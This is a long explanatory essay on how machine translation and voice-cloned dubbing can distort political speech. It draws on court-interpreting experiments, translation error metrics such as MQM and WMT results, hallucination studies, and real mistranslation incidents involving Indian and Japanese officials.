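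Hedging shows how committed a speaker is to a claim. A hedge can be a word or phrase, such as "probably" or "I think", a hesitation, or a voice that trails off. If a dubber shortens "We will probably sign in March" by dropping "probably", the government's forecast will sound like a promise. Hedges are also awkward to translate because people use them to be polite. A British minister who says "I'm not sure that's entirely wise" may be refusing outright, but a literal translation could persuade a foreign audience that the minister is undecided.

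Threats often contain no threatening words. "If your ships come back, we will be waiting for them" is a welcome or a warning depending on whether the speaker sounds cheerful or cold. The audience can normally tell which is meant because it knows whether the two countries are on good terms. But a viewer who comes across ten seconds of the speech on a phone may have little besides the voice to judge by.

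### Why the sound of a voice cannot simply be copied

A dubbing system cannot always preserve tone and emphasis by copying the original voice's pitch pattern onto the translation, partly because word order differs between languages. An English speaker who says "We did not promise them MONEY" raises the pitch at the end of the sentence. The usual German version, "Wir haben ihnen kein Geld versprochen", ends with the verb, so the copied peak would land on *versprochen* ("promised") and suggest that the government had offered money without promising it.

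Many languages also mark emphasis by means other than pitch. A Ukrainian speaker can put the negative particle *ne* directly before the part of the sentence being rejected. "My obitsialy yim ne hroshi", literally "We promised them not money", implies that they were promised something else. A French speaker might split the sentence in two and say "Ce n'est pas à eux que nous avons promis de l'argent" ("It is not to them that we promised money"). In Japanese, attaching the particle *wa* to the word for money can contrast money with other things. English stress therefore becomes a choice of wording in the translation, and a translator who has only a transcript cannot tell which wording to choose.

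Pitch may also distinguish one word from another, as in Mandarin, where *mǎi*, with a low or dipping pitch, means "buy" and *mài*, with a falling pitch, means "sell". If a system copied the sharp fall at the end of an angry English sentence onto *mǎi*, the word would sound more like *mài*. The use of pitch varies within English too. In Belfast, plain statements commonly end on a rise, which listeners elsewhere tend to associate with questions. In many other languages, copying that rise would make a Belfast politician's plain statements sound unsure.

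In *Discourse Strategies* (1982), the linguist John Gumperz described how such a mismatch affects people's opinions of each other. Indian and Pakistani women working in the staff cafeteria of a British airport had acquired a reputation for being surly. When they offered a customer gravy, they said "Gravy" with falling pitch, where a British server would have used rising pitch. The falling pitch was a normal way to ask by their own conventions, but British customers heard it as a rude announcement.

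Languages can mark sarcasm with opposite changes in pitch. In *Acoustic markers of sarcasm in Cantonese and English* (2009), Henry Cheang and Marc Pell recorded six Cantonese speakers talking sarcastically and sincerely, and compared the recordings with similar ones in English. The Cantonese speakers raised their average pitch to sound sarcastic, while the English speakers lowered theirs. Six people are too few to represent a language, but the result shows that copying a speaker's pitch into another language can remove the attitude it was meant to preserve.

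Interpreters sometimes have to put into words the politeness that a speaker conveys by tone of voice. A 2016 piece from NAJIT, the American association of court interpreters and translators, gives the example of a judge who asks "Do you understand your rights?" in a courteous voice. An Arabic speaker would express that courtesy in words. Court interpreters may not add anything, but the piece argues that this rule applies to units of meaning, not individual words, and that an interpreter who translated only the "bare" words would therefore be leaving something out.

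The choice between keeping a sound and keeping its function resembles Nida's choice between matching the wording and matching the effect. A translation should keep the function of emphasis, since a pitch peak on the wrong word is no use to the audience. The same usually holds for irony and politeness. Laughter, a sob or a four-second silence is different because it is an event in the speech, and people may want to know that it happened, however they interpret it.

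Preserving function also has a drawback, because a person or system must first decide what the function was. If a minister's remark could have been a joke or a threat, copying the delivery may preserve the ambiguity, whereas re-creating the "intended" tone means choosing one reading on the minister's behalf.

### Interpreted testimony

Researchers on court interpreting have studied for decades how such choices affect opinions of the speaker. Susan Berk-Seligson's *The Bilingual Courtroom* draws on seven months of observation in American federal, state and municipal courts, including 114 hours of recordings. The interpreters mostly regarded vocabulary as their main problem, but they also made lawyers' questions and witnesses' answers harsher or softer than the originals, usually without noticing. They could make a lawyer seem less aggressive to a witness, or a witness less cooperative to a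 lawyer. Some of their grammatical changes also altered how much blame a witness's account placed on someone.

Berk-Seligson then tested whether this mattered by playing recordings of Spanish testimony, interpreted into English, to people acting as mock jurors. She examined the effects of politeness, excessive formality, hedging and the passive voice, and of interpreters interrupting or prodding. The changes significantly affected how trustworthy, convincing, intelligent and competent the witness seemed. In her chapter *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (2002), she concludes that an interpreter who alters the politeness of testimony also alters the jurors' impression of the witness.

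The Open University course *Exploring languages and cultures* gives the direction of the effects, drawing on a 1996 legal article by Gibbons and Grabau. The article discusses an experiment with Spanish testimony and the same four qualities. When an interpreter translated a witness's "No" as "No, sir", mock jurors thought better of the witness. They also preferred witnesses whose interpreters used more formal English than the Spanish warranted. They judged witnesses less intelligent or trustworthy when interpreters used the passive voice, and they took hedges and words like "well" as signs of uncertainty.

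These experiments changed the wording of translated testimony but not its facts, and they are the best evidence that listeners attribute a translator's register to the speaker. The mock jurors could hear Spanish from one person and English from another, and the interpreter's "sir" still improved the witness's standing. A voice-cloned dub removes that reminder of the translator, so its audience would presumably be at least as ready to attribute added politeness to the speaker, although the courtroom experiments can't confirm this. Unlike witnesses, politicians often have audiences who already hold firm opinions of them, which one "sir" is unlikely to change.

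A witness's hesitation can affect the verdict as well as the impression listeners form. *Well…ah…* reports an experiment in which a prosecution witness testified either in English or in Spanish through an interpreter, with or without hedges and hesitations. The language made no difference to the number of guilty verdicts. Among the mock jurors who heard the interpreted testimony, 47% convicted the defendant when the witness spoke fluently and 34% when the witness hedged and hesitated. On these figures, an interpreter who left out every "well" and "ah" could make a conviction more likely.

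The effect also depended on the juror's dominant language. Most of the jurors knew Spanish well, so many could hear the hesitations for themselves, unlike the usual audience for a dub. The experiment varied the style of the testimony, not the accuracy of the interpreting, so it shows that hesitation matters to listeners but gives only indirect evidence of what happens when an interpreter removes it.

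Rough language raises a similar difficulty. Nakamura (2008), in *Impacts of Interpreters on Mock Judges*, analysed a mock trial that a Japanese interpreting association held in September 2007. The script gave the victim's group plenty of slang and foul expressions, and how the interpreters handled this language strongly affected what the mock lay judges thought of the people involved. One staged trial at a convention cannot establish how large the effect is, but it extends the evidence beyond Spanish and English, and to language that a political dubber may be tempted to clean up.

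Even an exact translation may change how listeners perceive a speaker. *Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* reports two experiments, with 302 English-speaking and 464 Spanish-speaking participants. All of them listened to mock investigative interviews with a 7-year-old and a 14-year-old, and half heard the interviews in a language they did not know well, through an interpreter. The translations were verbatim, yet the participants who relied on them perceived the young witnesses differently. Comparing a dub with its original is therefore a poor way to isolate the effect of a mistranslated tone, because some of the difference may come from hearing the speaker through a translation.

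### A change of voice with the same words

From October 1988 to September 1994, the British government in effect ran a large uncontrolled trial of replacing politicians' voices. The home secretary, Douglas Hurd, banned broadcasters from carrying the voices of representatives of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin and ten other republican and loyalist groups. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, wanted to deny terrorists "the oxygen of publicity". The ban covered voices but not words, so broadcasters hired actors to speak the words, often in time with the speaker's lips.

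The ban could produce absurd results. In a documentary that the journalist Peter Taylor made in the Maze Prison, prisoners could talk about their personal lives in their own voices, but an actor had to speak for the IRA prisoners' food spokesman when he complained about the size of the sausage rolls. When the American network CNN once showed an interview with Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, nobody realised that the voice was an actor's. According to Boston College, Robert Savage, a historian of the ban, concludes that it failed to ease the conflict. That is weak evidence about whether the actors made anyone less persuasive, because so much else affected the conflict.

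Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2025) tested the question experimentally in *I Was Never in the AI.R.A*. They reasoned that a ban on voices alone implied that the originals were more convincing or legitimate than an actor's version. They used AI to alter the voices in footage of two well-known Northern Irish politicians in three different ways. Each of the 636 participants was assigned either the unedited version or one of the three altered ones. The altered voices significantly reduced the speakers' perceived charisma, credibility and legitimacy. Participants also strongly disapproved of using AI to revoice historical footage.

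The experiment changed only the politicians' voices and kept their speech in English, so mistranslation cannot explain the result. The result applies less directly to dubbing. Synthetic voices may have lowered the ratings because they lost something in the politicians' delivery or because they sounded artificial, and people who recognised a famous politician may have noticed that the voice was wrong. Foreign viewers who have never heard the politician speak would not notice the wrong voice, so they might lower their ratings of him less. They might also be more likely to mistake a dull synthetic delivery for his own.

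On this evidence, a dub can get all the words right and still make a politician seem less credible. Politicians have at least as much reason to fear this as the opposite effect, a common worry about cloned voices, which is that they will make politicians too persuasive abroad. In both cases, listeners are judging the politician by something the software did.

*Expressivity and Speech Synthesis* (2024), a survey of expressive speech technology, argues that slight alterations that put a speaker in a bad light are much harder to identify than outright fakes, which people can check against the facts and refute. The survey does not test this claim, but it is plausible. Fridman's critics could show that an English phrase was wrong by printing the Ukrainian beside it. It would have been far harder for them to prove that the president sounded a little more petulant in English.

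### Videos translated by AI

The experiments closest to automatic dubbing concern advertising. Wahid, Han and colleagues, in *Generative AI for Video Translation* (2026), invented a mobile games company and made short social media videos for it in English and Indonesian. They used HeyGen, a commercial tool that translates a video, re-creates the speaker's voice and alters the lip movements to match. Participants saw either the tool's translation or a video of a man speaking their language himself, which served as the human translation. They rated how well they understood the language, how natural the video seemed, how native the speaker sounded, and how likely they were to like, share or comment on the video.

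The first experiment, on translation from English to Indonesian, had 140 participants, whom two of the researchers recruited through their own networks in Indonesia. Participants found the AI version harder to understand than the human one, less natural and much less native in accent. The difference between the two videos accounted for about 31% of the variation in accent ratings that the control variables did not explain, compared with 4% for naturalness and 3% for comprehension. The comprehension result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

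The second experiment went from Indonesian to English, with 161 participants in the United States and Britain. The AI version again did worse on naturalness and accent, with the gap in accent accounting for 41% of the remaining variation. This time, participants found the AI version easier to understand. The researchers suggest that AI systems translate better into English because their training data contain so much of it. That could explain why the AI version was easy to understand, but hardly why it was easier to understand than an Englishman speaking English. Because the experiment used only one video of each version, the Englishman's diction or pace is as good an explanation.

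The method of translation did not significantly affect whether people intended to engage with the video in either experiment. That is mildly reassuring for advertisers, though samples of this size could easily miss a small effect. It is very limited evidence about political speech, because willingness to share an advert for a game differs from a voter's belief that a president is lying.

These tests did not isolate the effect of translation, because the translated versions also had a different speaker, a synthetic voice and altered lips. The researchers did find no significant difference between the men in attractiveness or persuasiveness. The tests also covered only one tool and one pair of languages, and newer systems may sound more native. The accent finding still matters to anyone who dubs a politician. The researchers note that foreign accents can weaken a marketing message, and the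 same could happen to a political one if software gave a president who speaks flawless Indonesian a foreign accent in English.

Wahid and colleagues did not ask viewers whether they trusted the speaker or what attitude they thought he had. To test the effect of a mistranslated tone, researchers could dub one political speech twice with the same cloned voice and the same words, keeping the anger in one version and softening it in the other. They would ask viewers of each dub, and native speakers who had watched the original, how angry the politician was and whether they believed him. If viewers of the softened dub described a calmer politician than the native speakers did, the delivery alone would have misled them.

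## Errors in the translated words

Anyone who knows both languages can point to a wrong word in a dub, whereas it would be hard to prove that the dub made a politician sound petulant. Machine translation researchers have detailed methods for classifying and counting wrong words, but they designed them to compare systems over thousands of sentences, and a single mistranslated sentence can embarrass a head of government.

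In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, paid his last respects to B. Saroja Devi, a film star who had died the day before. His office announced the visit on social media in Kannada, the state's main language. Meta's automatic English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday", followed by an ungrammatical mention of the actress and the last respects. K. V. Prabhakar, his media adviser, asked Meta to suspend automatic translation of Kannada until it was reliable. Siddaramaiah warned that faulty translation was especially dangerous in official communications. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem.

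Kannada word order may explain the error. A relative clause in Kannada comes before the noun it describes, so a sentence of this kind runs roughly "Siddaramaiah, yesterday-having-died film star's body saw". The software reported the wrong person's death, apparently because it attached "yesterday-having-died" to the name before it instead of the noun after it.

### How annotators classify and count errors

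The standard scheme for describing such errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two European research projects between 2012 and 2018. An annotator compares the source with the translation, highlights each error, and labels its type and severity. *MAATS* (2025), which describes an AI translation system that checks its own drafts against MQM, lists seven main types of error. The examples here are invented.

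| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mistranslations, omissions, additions | "We will not sign" becomes "We will sign" |
| Terminology | Wrong terms, ignored glossaries | "Senate" for a body that calls itself the Federal Council |
| Linguistic conventions | Grammar, spelling, punctuation | "The ministers agrees" |
| Style | Awkward or overly literal phrasing | "We take this theme with great seriousness" |
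| Locale conventions | Formats for dates, numbers and currencies | "3/4" for 3 April in a text for Americans |
| Audience appropriateness | Jargon or offensive wording | "Fiscal multiplier" in a speech to schoolchildren |
| Design and markup | Layout and formatting | A caption that runs off the screen |

The sentence about Siddaramaiah contains an accuracy error, specifically a mistranslation. Its severity is harder to settle. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's best-known public evaluation, and its MQM weights come from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had professional translators annotate the output of leading systems from the 2020 evaluation and set these penalties:

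- 25 points for a "non-translation", a segment too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors
- 5 points for any other major error
- 1 point for a minor error
- 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error
- nothing for a "neutral" remark, which records only the annotator's taste

For one annotator and one segment, the penalty is therefore

penalty = 25*N* + 5*M* + *m* + 0.1*p*

where *N* is 1 for a non-translation and 0 otherwise, *M* is the number of other major errors, *m* the number of minor errors apart from punctuation, and *p* the number of minor punctuation errors. The segment's score is the average over its annotators, and a system's score is the average over all segments, so lower is better. Freitag and colleagues let annotators mark at most five errors per segment, which capped the penalty at 25. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), a description of Google's automatic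 scoring tools, the most recent WMT data have no cap.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights for major errors from 1 to 10, the value the MQM standard recommended. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart, so the weight has little to do with harm. They also removed the "critical" severity, which many versions of MQM include, because its definition often depends on the context and they expected annotators to apply it subjectively. That was sensible for ranking general-purpose systems, but it means that a false report of a chief minister's death counts for the same 5 points as any other major mistranslation.

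Restoring the critical level would not help if annotators defined it badly. *MAATS* reserves it for errors that stop people understanding the text, but the mistranslation "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday" is easy to understand. For public figures, it would be more useful to define a critical error as one that changes a fact, commitment, name or attitude that matters to the audience.

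### What a total conceals

Suppose a finance minister gives a 200-sentence speech that includes the sentence "We will not cut pensions before the election, whatever the central bank advises." One system translates the speech correctly but clumsily, with ten minor slips such as an unnecessary "the" or stiff word order. Another translates it elegantly but makes two major errors, both in that sentence. It drops the "not" and turns the central bank into the World Bank.

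| | Minor errors | Major errors | Total penalty | Average per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy translation | 10 | 0 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0.05 |
| Elegant translation | 0 | 2 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 0.05 |

(Under the five-error limit, the ten slips would have to be spread over at least two sentences.) The two translations have the same score, although only the elegant one contains a pension cut that the minister had ruled out. If that system had got the bank right, its total would have been 5, and it would have scored better than the clumsy one even with the policy reversed.

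Averaging makes the reversal even harder to see. The best human translator in the 2020 English–German data had a penalty of 0.75 per segment, which comes to 150 points for a speech of 200 segments. One lost "not" adds 5 points and raises the average only to 0.775. Listeners couldn't hear that difference in general quality, even though the missing word reverses a policy that affects pensioners. A publisher can therefore use a system's MQM score to estimate roughly how much editing its output needs, but not to tell whether a particular speech contains a disastrous error.

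### How good the best systems are

In the 2020 annotations, human translations still received clearly lower penalties than machine translations. From English to German, Freitag and colleagues found penalties of 0.75 to 1.41 for three human translations and 2.02 for the best machine translation. From Chinese to English, the penalties were 3.43 and 3.62 for two human translations and 5.03 for the best machine translation.

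Five years later, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported different results in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They collected translations from 60 systems and had people evaluate the leading ones in 16 language pairs. For most pairs, the annotators marked minor and major errors and gave each passage an overall score from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs, and it equalled or beat the human translation in ten of those. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that included a human translation.

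| Language pair | Best machine | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 90.1 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

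Each language pair had its own annotators, who differed in strictness, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Agreement between annotators also varied, with a correlation between their scores of 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.23 for Chinese. The human translations came from professional agencies and did not get the repeated checking that a sworn translation receives, so a machine that outscores them would not necessarily outscore the people who translate treaties. Progress is also far from universal. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, systems often answered in Swahili, and even the human translation scored below 10.

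Speech was the hardest material to translate, which matters more for dubbing than the overall ranking does. The organisers cut clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos and supplied automatic transcripts, though participants could use the original audio instead. From English to Russian, the best system scored 83.6 on news and 77.0 on speech. From English to Italian, the scores were 86.1 and 71.9. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that speech recognition errors lowered the speech scores. From Czech to German, however, the best system did slightly better on speech (90.4) than on news (88.8).

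These scores probably understate how well the systems handle ordinary material, since the organisers chose difficult news, speech and social media texts. But none of the 16 pairs involved translation into English, the direction in which Zelensky's and Siddaramaiah's words were mistranslated.

By 2026, evaluators needed ways to measure systems that often translated better than the humans they were compared with. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machines now surpass the human reference on measures of accuracy, and that the ranking of systems changes with the evaluation method. WMT's own ESA scores separated eight systems into two distinguishable groups, while a more refined procedure separated them into seven. For its 2026 round, WMT planned contrastive human evaluation, in which people judge translations against each other.

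### Invented content

In January 2026, around India's Republic Day, Narendra Modi posted a friendly message to the Maldives in Dhivehi, the country's national language. Grok, the Elon Musk AI model that translates posts on the social network X, produced an English version that referred to a government that had taken part in anti-India campaigns. Modi had not mentioned this. Mohamed Muizzu, the Maldivian president, had won office in 2023 after campaigning under the slogan "India Out", though relations had improved since. A model trained on years of news about that quarrel might well produce such a sentence when it had trouble interpreting the Dhivehi.

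In MQM, this is a major accuracy error of the type called addition. An annotator who found none of the greeting in the translation could instead mark the whole segment as a non-translation, which carries a penalty of 25 points instead of 5. Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the source.

A widely repeated statistic overstates how often this happens in ordinary use. Voss (2026), in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, reported that language models hallucinate in translation "at rates between 33% and nearly 60%". At those rates, viewers would hear invented content every few seconds in a dubbed interview. The figure comes from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, in which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured something much narrower.

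Wu and colleagues built a harder test for hallucinations in translation because leading models had stopped hallucinating on the existing ones. Four commercial models translated about 4 million English texts into 11 languages, producing some 16 million translations. Three other models voted on which translations contained hallucinations, and five professional linguists checked the candidates and confirmed 5,435 cases, about one in 3,000 translations. The source texts of those cases became the test, so every item had already caused at least one model to hallucinate. Of the 17 models tested, most hallucinated on 33% to 58% of the items, and one small model did so on 84%.

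The test items were therefore heavily selected for difficulty. The percentages are useful for comparing models on hard cases, but they don't estimate how often a viewer will encounter invented content. For the unselected texts, Wu and colleagues reported the highest rate, about 0.24%, in texts of fewer than 50 characters. The rate fell for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones. Voss mentions neither the selection nor these lower rates.

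Most of these failures would also be obvious. The study sorts hallucinations into four kinds: text left in the source language, text in the wrong language, endless repetition, and extraneous additions. About two-thirds of the cases from two of the four models were in the wrong language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese. An American who hears a president speak Portuguese in an English dub will notice the error. Additions are more dangerous. In one example, the Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" added that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, an online shop. Additions made up 69% of the hallucinations from one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

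Even at a rate of one in 3,000 sentences, roughly one in six hour-long speeches would contain a hallucination of some kind, assuming that a speech has 500 sentences and that the rate is the same for political speech as for the texts in the study. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But all 11 language pairs were from English into widely used languages, for which systems have plenty of training data, so the rate may be higher for other languages.

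Hallucination rates are far higher for languages with little data. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found rates well above 10% in some translation directions with older systems. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested recent models on translation into English from languages including Dinka (South Sudan) and Kanuri (Lake Chad region). Hallucinations were common in both. For medical conversations, many of the outputs were entirely invented. Some inventions stayed on topic, and others added material to a correct translation. Many had religious themes, and some were racist, violent or full of misinformation. Dhivehi has only a few hundred thousand speakers, so Grok's failure fits this pattern better than the one for major languages.

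*HAT*, a 2026 dataset, may soon give researchers better estimates. It contains 350,959 examples in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the exact passages that a system had made up.

### Names, negation and idioms

Good systems still get proper names wrong, and these errors can matter. Kocmi and colleagues report that a specialised test of English–Russian translation in 2025 found high error rates in proper names, technical terms and semantic roles (who did what to whom). The translation that wrongly reported Siddaramaiah's death made the same kind of mistake with semantic roles.

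A correct name can also cause a scandal. Japan administers a group of islands in the East China Sea and calls them the Senkaku Islands, while China claims them and calls them Diaoyu. In February 2025, automatic Chinese subtitles on the international online service of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, used the name Diaoyu. NHK considered the wording inappropriate and ended the automatic subtitles. It had reason to be sensitive, because in August 2024 a contract announcer on its Chinese-language radio news had departed from the script to say the islands belonged to China.

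Diaoyu is normal usage in Chinese, and a translator looking for Nida's "closest natural equivalent" might well choose it. The Japanese government, however, uses the Chinese reading of the characters for Senkaku when it writes in Chinese. An annotator who had only the source and the subtitle would probably mark nothing, or at most query the name. One who knew NHK's house style would mark a terminology error, and *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), a study of automatic error detection, lists "organization terminology" as a subtype for such cases. NHK's subtitle was therefore wrong because it didn't meet NHK's own requirements for a translation, even though it was normal Chinese. If a Japanese prime minister had been speaking, the subtitle would also have made the prime minister appear to use the other side's name for the islands.

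WMT's annotators had a similar difficulty with Serbian, which people write in either Cyrillic or Latin letters, depending partly on context and political preference. The translations were supposed to be in Cyrillic. When a translation used Latin letters, some annotators marked every word as an error, and their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90.

Lost negation is rarer, but dropping a "not" can do more damage than dropping any other word in a speech. In *It's not a Non-Issue*, Hossain and colleagues (2020) examined 17 translation directions and found that the presence of negation could reduce translation quality, in some cases by more than 60%. They tested systems that predate current language models, so that figure can't be assumed to hold for current dubs. But negation still often depends on one short word or ending, and a speech recogniser that transcribes "can't" as "can" removes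 it before translation starts.

Idioms remain difficult for a different reason, since the system has to detect that the words don't have their usual meaning. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) examined idioms and phrasal verbs such as "give up" in English source sentences. One of its tests compared people's ratings of translations of sentences with and without these expressions, using the four best WMT systems for each language pair and year from 2017 to 2024. The expressions lowered translation quality.

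The best systems have improved here too. In an extra check of 40 documents in Serbian, a researcher marked passages that departed from the English wording but sounded completely natural and kept the meaning. Such passages made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, 3.6% in Gemini's and less than 1% in the one by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A smaller system scored highest, at 5.7%, but also made more errors than the human translator. Because only one person judged the translations, and in only one language, the order of the systems matters less than the finding that idiomatic skill and accuracy don't always go together.

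### Flattened register and shifted sentiment

MQM treats how something is said as secondary to what is said. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) count register errors under fluency, and *Rubric-as-Experts* counts them under style. Because none of the three counts them under accuracy, a German translation in which one president addresses another with the informal *du* could have a perfect accuracy score. The scheme that Freitag and colleagues used has no category for tone or emphasis, so an annotator who notices that a furious sentence has become mild must mark it as "mistranslation" or "awkward style", or leave it unmarked.

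Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that annotators who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that has none but misses the author's voice. A translation of a politician's words could likewise miss the speaker's voice without having points deducted.

One of the WMT tests provides some direct evidence of flattening. It used posts from the discussion site Reddit, full of slang, misspellings and stretched words such as "mooooorreeee", and some systems turned these posts into much more standard language than others did. Politicians don't often talk like Reddit users, but a populist who speaks in slang or a minister who swears depends on the same features of language. WMT planned to test formal and informal "voice" and emotional style directly in 2026, including whether a system can reproduce the informality of "tbh"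 or the excitement of "WHAT?!?!" on request.

Systems also have to choose the speaker's gender when the source doesn't show it. In Russian and Serbian, a past-tense verb shows whether "I" is a man or a woman, but in English it doesn't. A test with 1,000 first-person product reviews found that most systems preferred masculine forms and none preferred feminine ones overall. In each language, seven systems appeared balanced, but only because they chose masculine forms for some products and feminine forms for others. A voice-cloned dub of a woman prime minister could have her say "I decided" in Russian with the masculine verb form. MQM annotators can mark this as a gender mismatch, which counts against accuracy.

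A translation can change the sentiment of a text even when no single word looks wrong. Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko (2016), in *How Translation Alters Sentiment*, had people judge the sentiment of Arabic social media posts and of their English translations, and the judgements sometimes differed. Translation systems were much cruder in 2016 than they are now, so the study shows that the effect exists but not how large it is today. Its method suits political speech well, because it measures the attitude readers perceive and doesn't rely on an annotator to find the word that caused the shift.

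### Why fluent errors go unnoticed

A viewer who doesn't know the source language can judge a translation only by whether it sounds right and makes sense, so they can miss a well-written sentence with the wrong meaning. Voss gives the example of "sanction", which can mean either to approve or to penalise. A system that picks the wrong sense could write "Parliament approved the company" instead of "Parliament penalised the company", and both sentences read equally well. Voss also describes an American hospital that in 2024 found serious terminology errors in 47 documents for patients, after a supplier had quietly switched to consumer AI tools. Reviewers had not objected, because the text sounded fine.

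The 2020 WMT data show how easily people miss translation errors. Crowd workers scored Chinese-to-English translations by comparing each with a reference translation, and their scores put one professional's translation last of nine. The same translation came second of ten when Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark each error against the Chinese. From English to German, the best machine came closer to the best human translator in fluency than in accuracy. Its penalty for fluency errors was about twice the human's (0.61 against 0.28), while its penalty for accuracy errors was about three times as high (1.40 against 0.47).

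Even experts make mistakes when checking translations. In the 2025 Serbian evaluation, annotators failed to mark some words that were obviously wrong or did not exist, and marked some correct passages as errors. They had the source in front of them and were looking for mistakes, which is more than the audience of a dub can do.

Language models also tend to make plausible errors, because they build sentences from words that are likely to follow one another. "India Out" had been a real campaign, so readers who knew the region's politics might have found Grok's version of Modi's greeting easier to believe than readers who didn't. The wrist line may also have seemed plausible, because "slapped on the wrist" is a common English phrase.

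Meta's sentence about Siddaramaiah was less fluent, becoming ungrammatical after the first few words, and a careful reader could tell that a machine had confused two people. A dub would have made the error harder to notice, because listeners can't go back to the start of a sentence and a synthetic voice can give broken grammar the steady rhythm of a finished statement.

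## Errors in the synthetic delivery

A dub can mislead even when every word is translated correctly. Suppose a prime minister says coldly of an ally that has just abstained in an important vote, "We will not forget this." The words could be a threat or a promise of gratitude, and the audience relies on the voice to tell which. A synthetic voice can read the line flatly and lose the anger, or read it warmly and turn the threat into thanks. It can also stress "we" when the prime minister did not, which hints that others will forget.

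Loss of emotion can mislead viewers, even though it may seem the mildest of these errors. Every voice has some tone, so viewers who hear no anger will probably conclude that the prime minister was calm. They are more likely to mistake missing anger for self-control when the synthetic voice sounds natural, because they know not to read much into a robotic one.

### How emotion goes missing

The usual pipeline passes only text to the synthesizer, which then produces a delivery that its training makes plausible for those words in that voice. "We will not forget this" is at least as likely to sound grateful as menacing, so a speaker's threat could be dubbed as thanks.

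Models that translate speech directly can use the original sound. Meta's SeamlessExpressive was an early public attempt to preserve prosody from the original speech, and *Seamless* (2023) combined it with a live translation model. Meta designed the combined system to keep the tone and vocal style of a whole sentence but dropped the goal of preserving speech rate and pauses. Preliminary user tests suggested that people didn't mind, though this may be less true for a speaker who pauses for effect than for conversation.

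*STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much emotion six speech translation systems preserve, using 32.6 hours of Chinese and English speech from drama, audiobooks, advertisements, interviews, news and commentary. The researchers had no recordings of the same people expressing the same feelings in both languages, so they compared descriptions of the original and translated clips. One AI model described how each clip sounded, and a second condensed that description into a sentence about its emotion. A language model then rated how well the two descriptions matched on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means the same emotion with minor differences and 2 means a basically different emotion.

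Detection software marked where laughter, crying, sighs and other non-verbal sounds occurred, and the language model compared their type, number, order and position in 901 clips. The scoring rules penalise added sounds as well as missing ones. One added breath lowers the score by at most one point, but an added laugh can lower it to 2.

| System (Chinese to English) | Design | Emotion | Non-verbal sounds | BLEU |
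|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Stage | Chain | 1.73 | 2.25 | 38.2 |
| Two-Stage | Chain | 1.68 | 2.31 | 41.6 |
| UniSS | Direct | 3.61 | 1.31 | 28.6 |
| Step-Audio 2 | Direct | 3.57 | 1.58 | 30.8 |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | Direct | 3.34 | 1.25 | 26.0 |
| SeamlessExpressive | Direct | 3.10 | 1.29 | 17.8 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, on a scale up to 100. The highest emotion score in either direction was 3.82, for UniSS from English to Chinese. Cheng and several of the same colleagues built UniSS, but the other direct models also scored far above the chained systems.

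On these results, a publisher has to choose between accurate words and roughly the right emotion. The chains translated best but scored below 2 for emotion, even though they cloned the speaker's voice. The gap in translation is probably smaller than the BLEU scores suggest, because the reference translations came from a model in Alibaba's Qwen family and both chains also used Qwen models to translate. The chains still scored higher on a quality measure that uses no reference, but by a smaller margin (0.84 and 0.83 against 0.79 for UniSS).

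The chains did better with laughter because a laugh is an event that a transcript can record as "[laughter]" for the synthesizer to perform. Anger runs through a whole sentence, and describing it in words hardly helped. In the two-stage chain, a model that had received the original audio wrote an instruction about emotion and style for the synthesizer, but the emotion score was 1.68 with the instruction and 1.67 without it. Adding a note such as "speak coldly" to the text therefore may not make the dubbed prime minister sound cold, at least with the synthesizer that Cheng and colleagues used.

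All six systems scored at least 3.9 for scenario style, the benchmark's measure of whether a clip still sounds like a news report, an interview or a scene from a drama. A dub can evidently sound like a political interview and still have the wrong emotion, so viewers can't tell from the general style that the emotion is wrong.

The automatic scores are good enough to establish the large gap between chains and direct models. On 160 pairs of clips that people also rated, the emotion scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.52, while one person's ratings correlated with another's at 0.58. For non-verbal sounds, the correlations were 0.52 between the scores and the human ratings and 0.79 between people. The researchers first removed pairs on which the raters disagreed widely, so agreement on ordinary clips may be lower.

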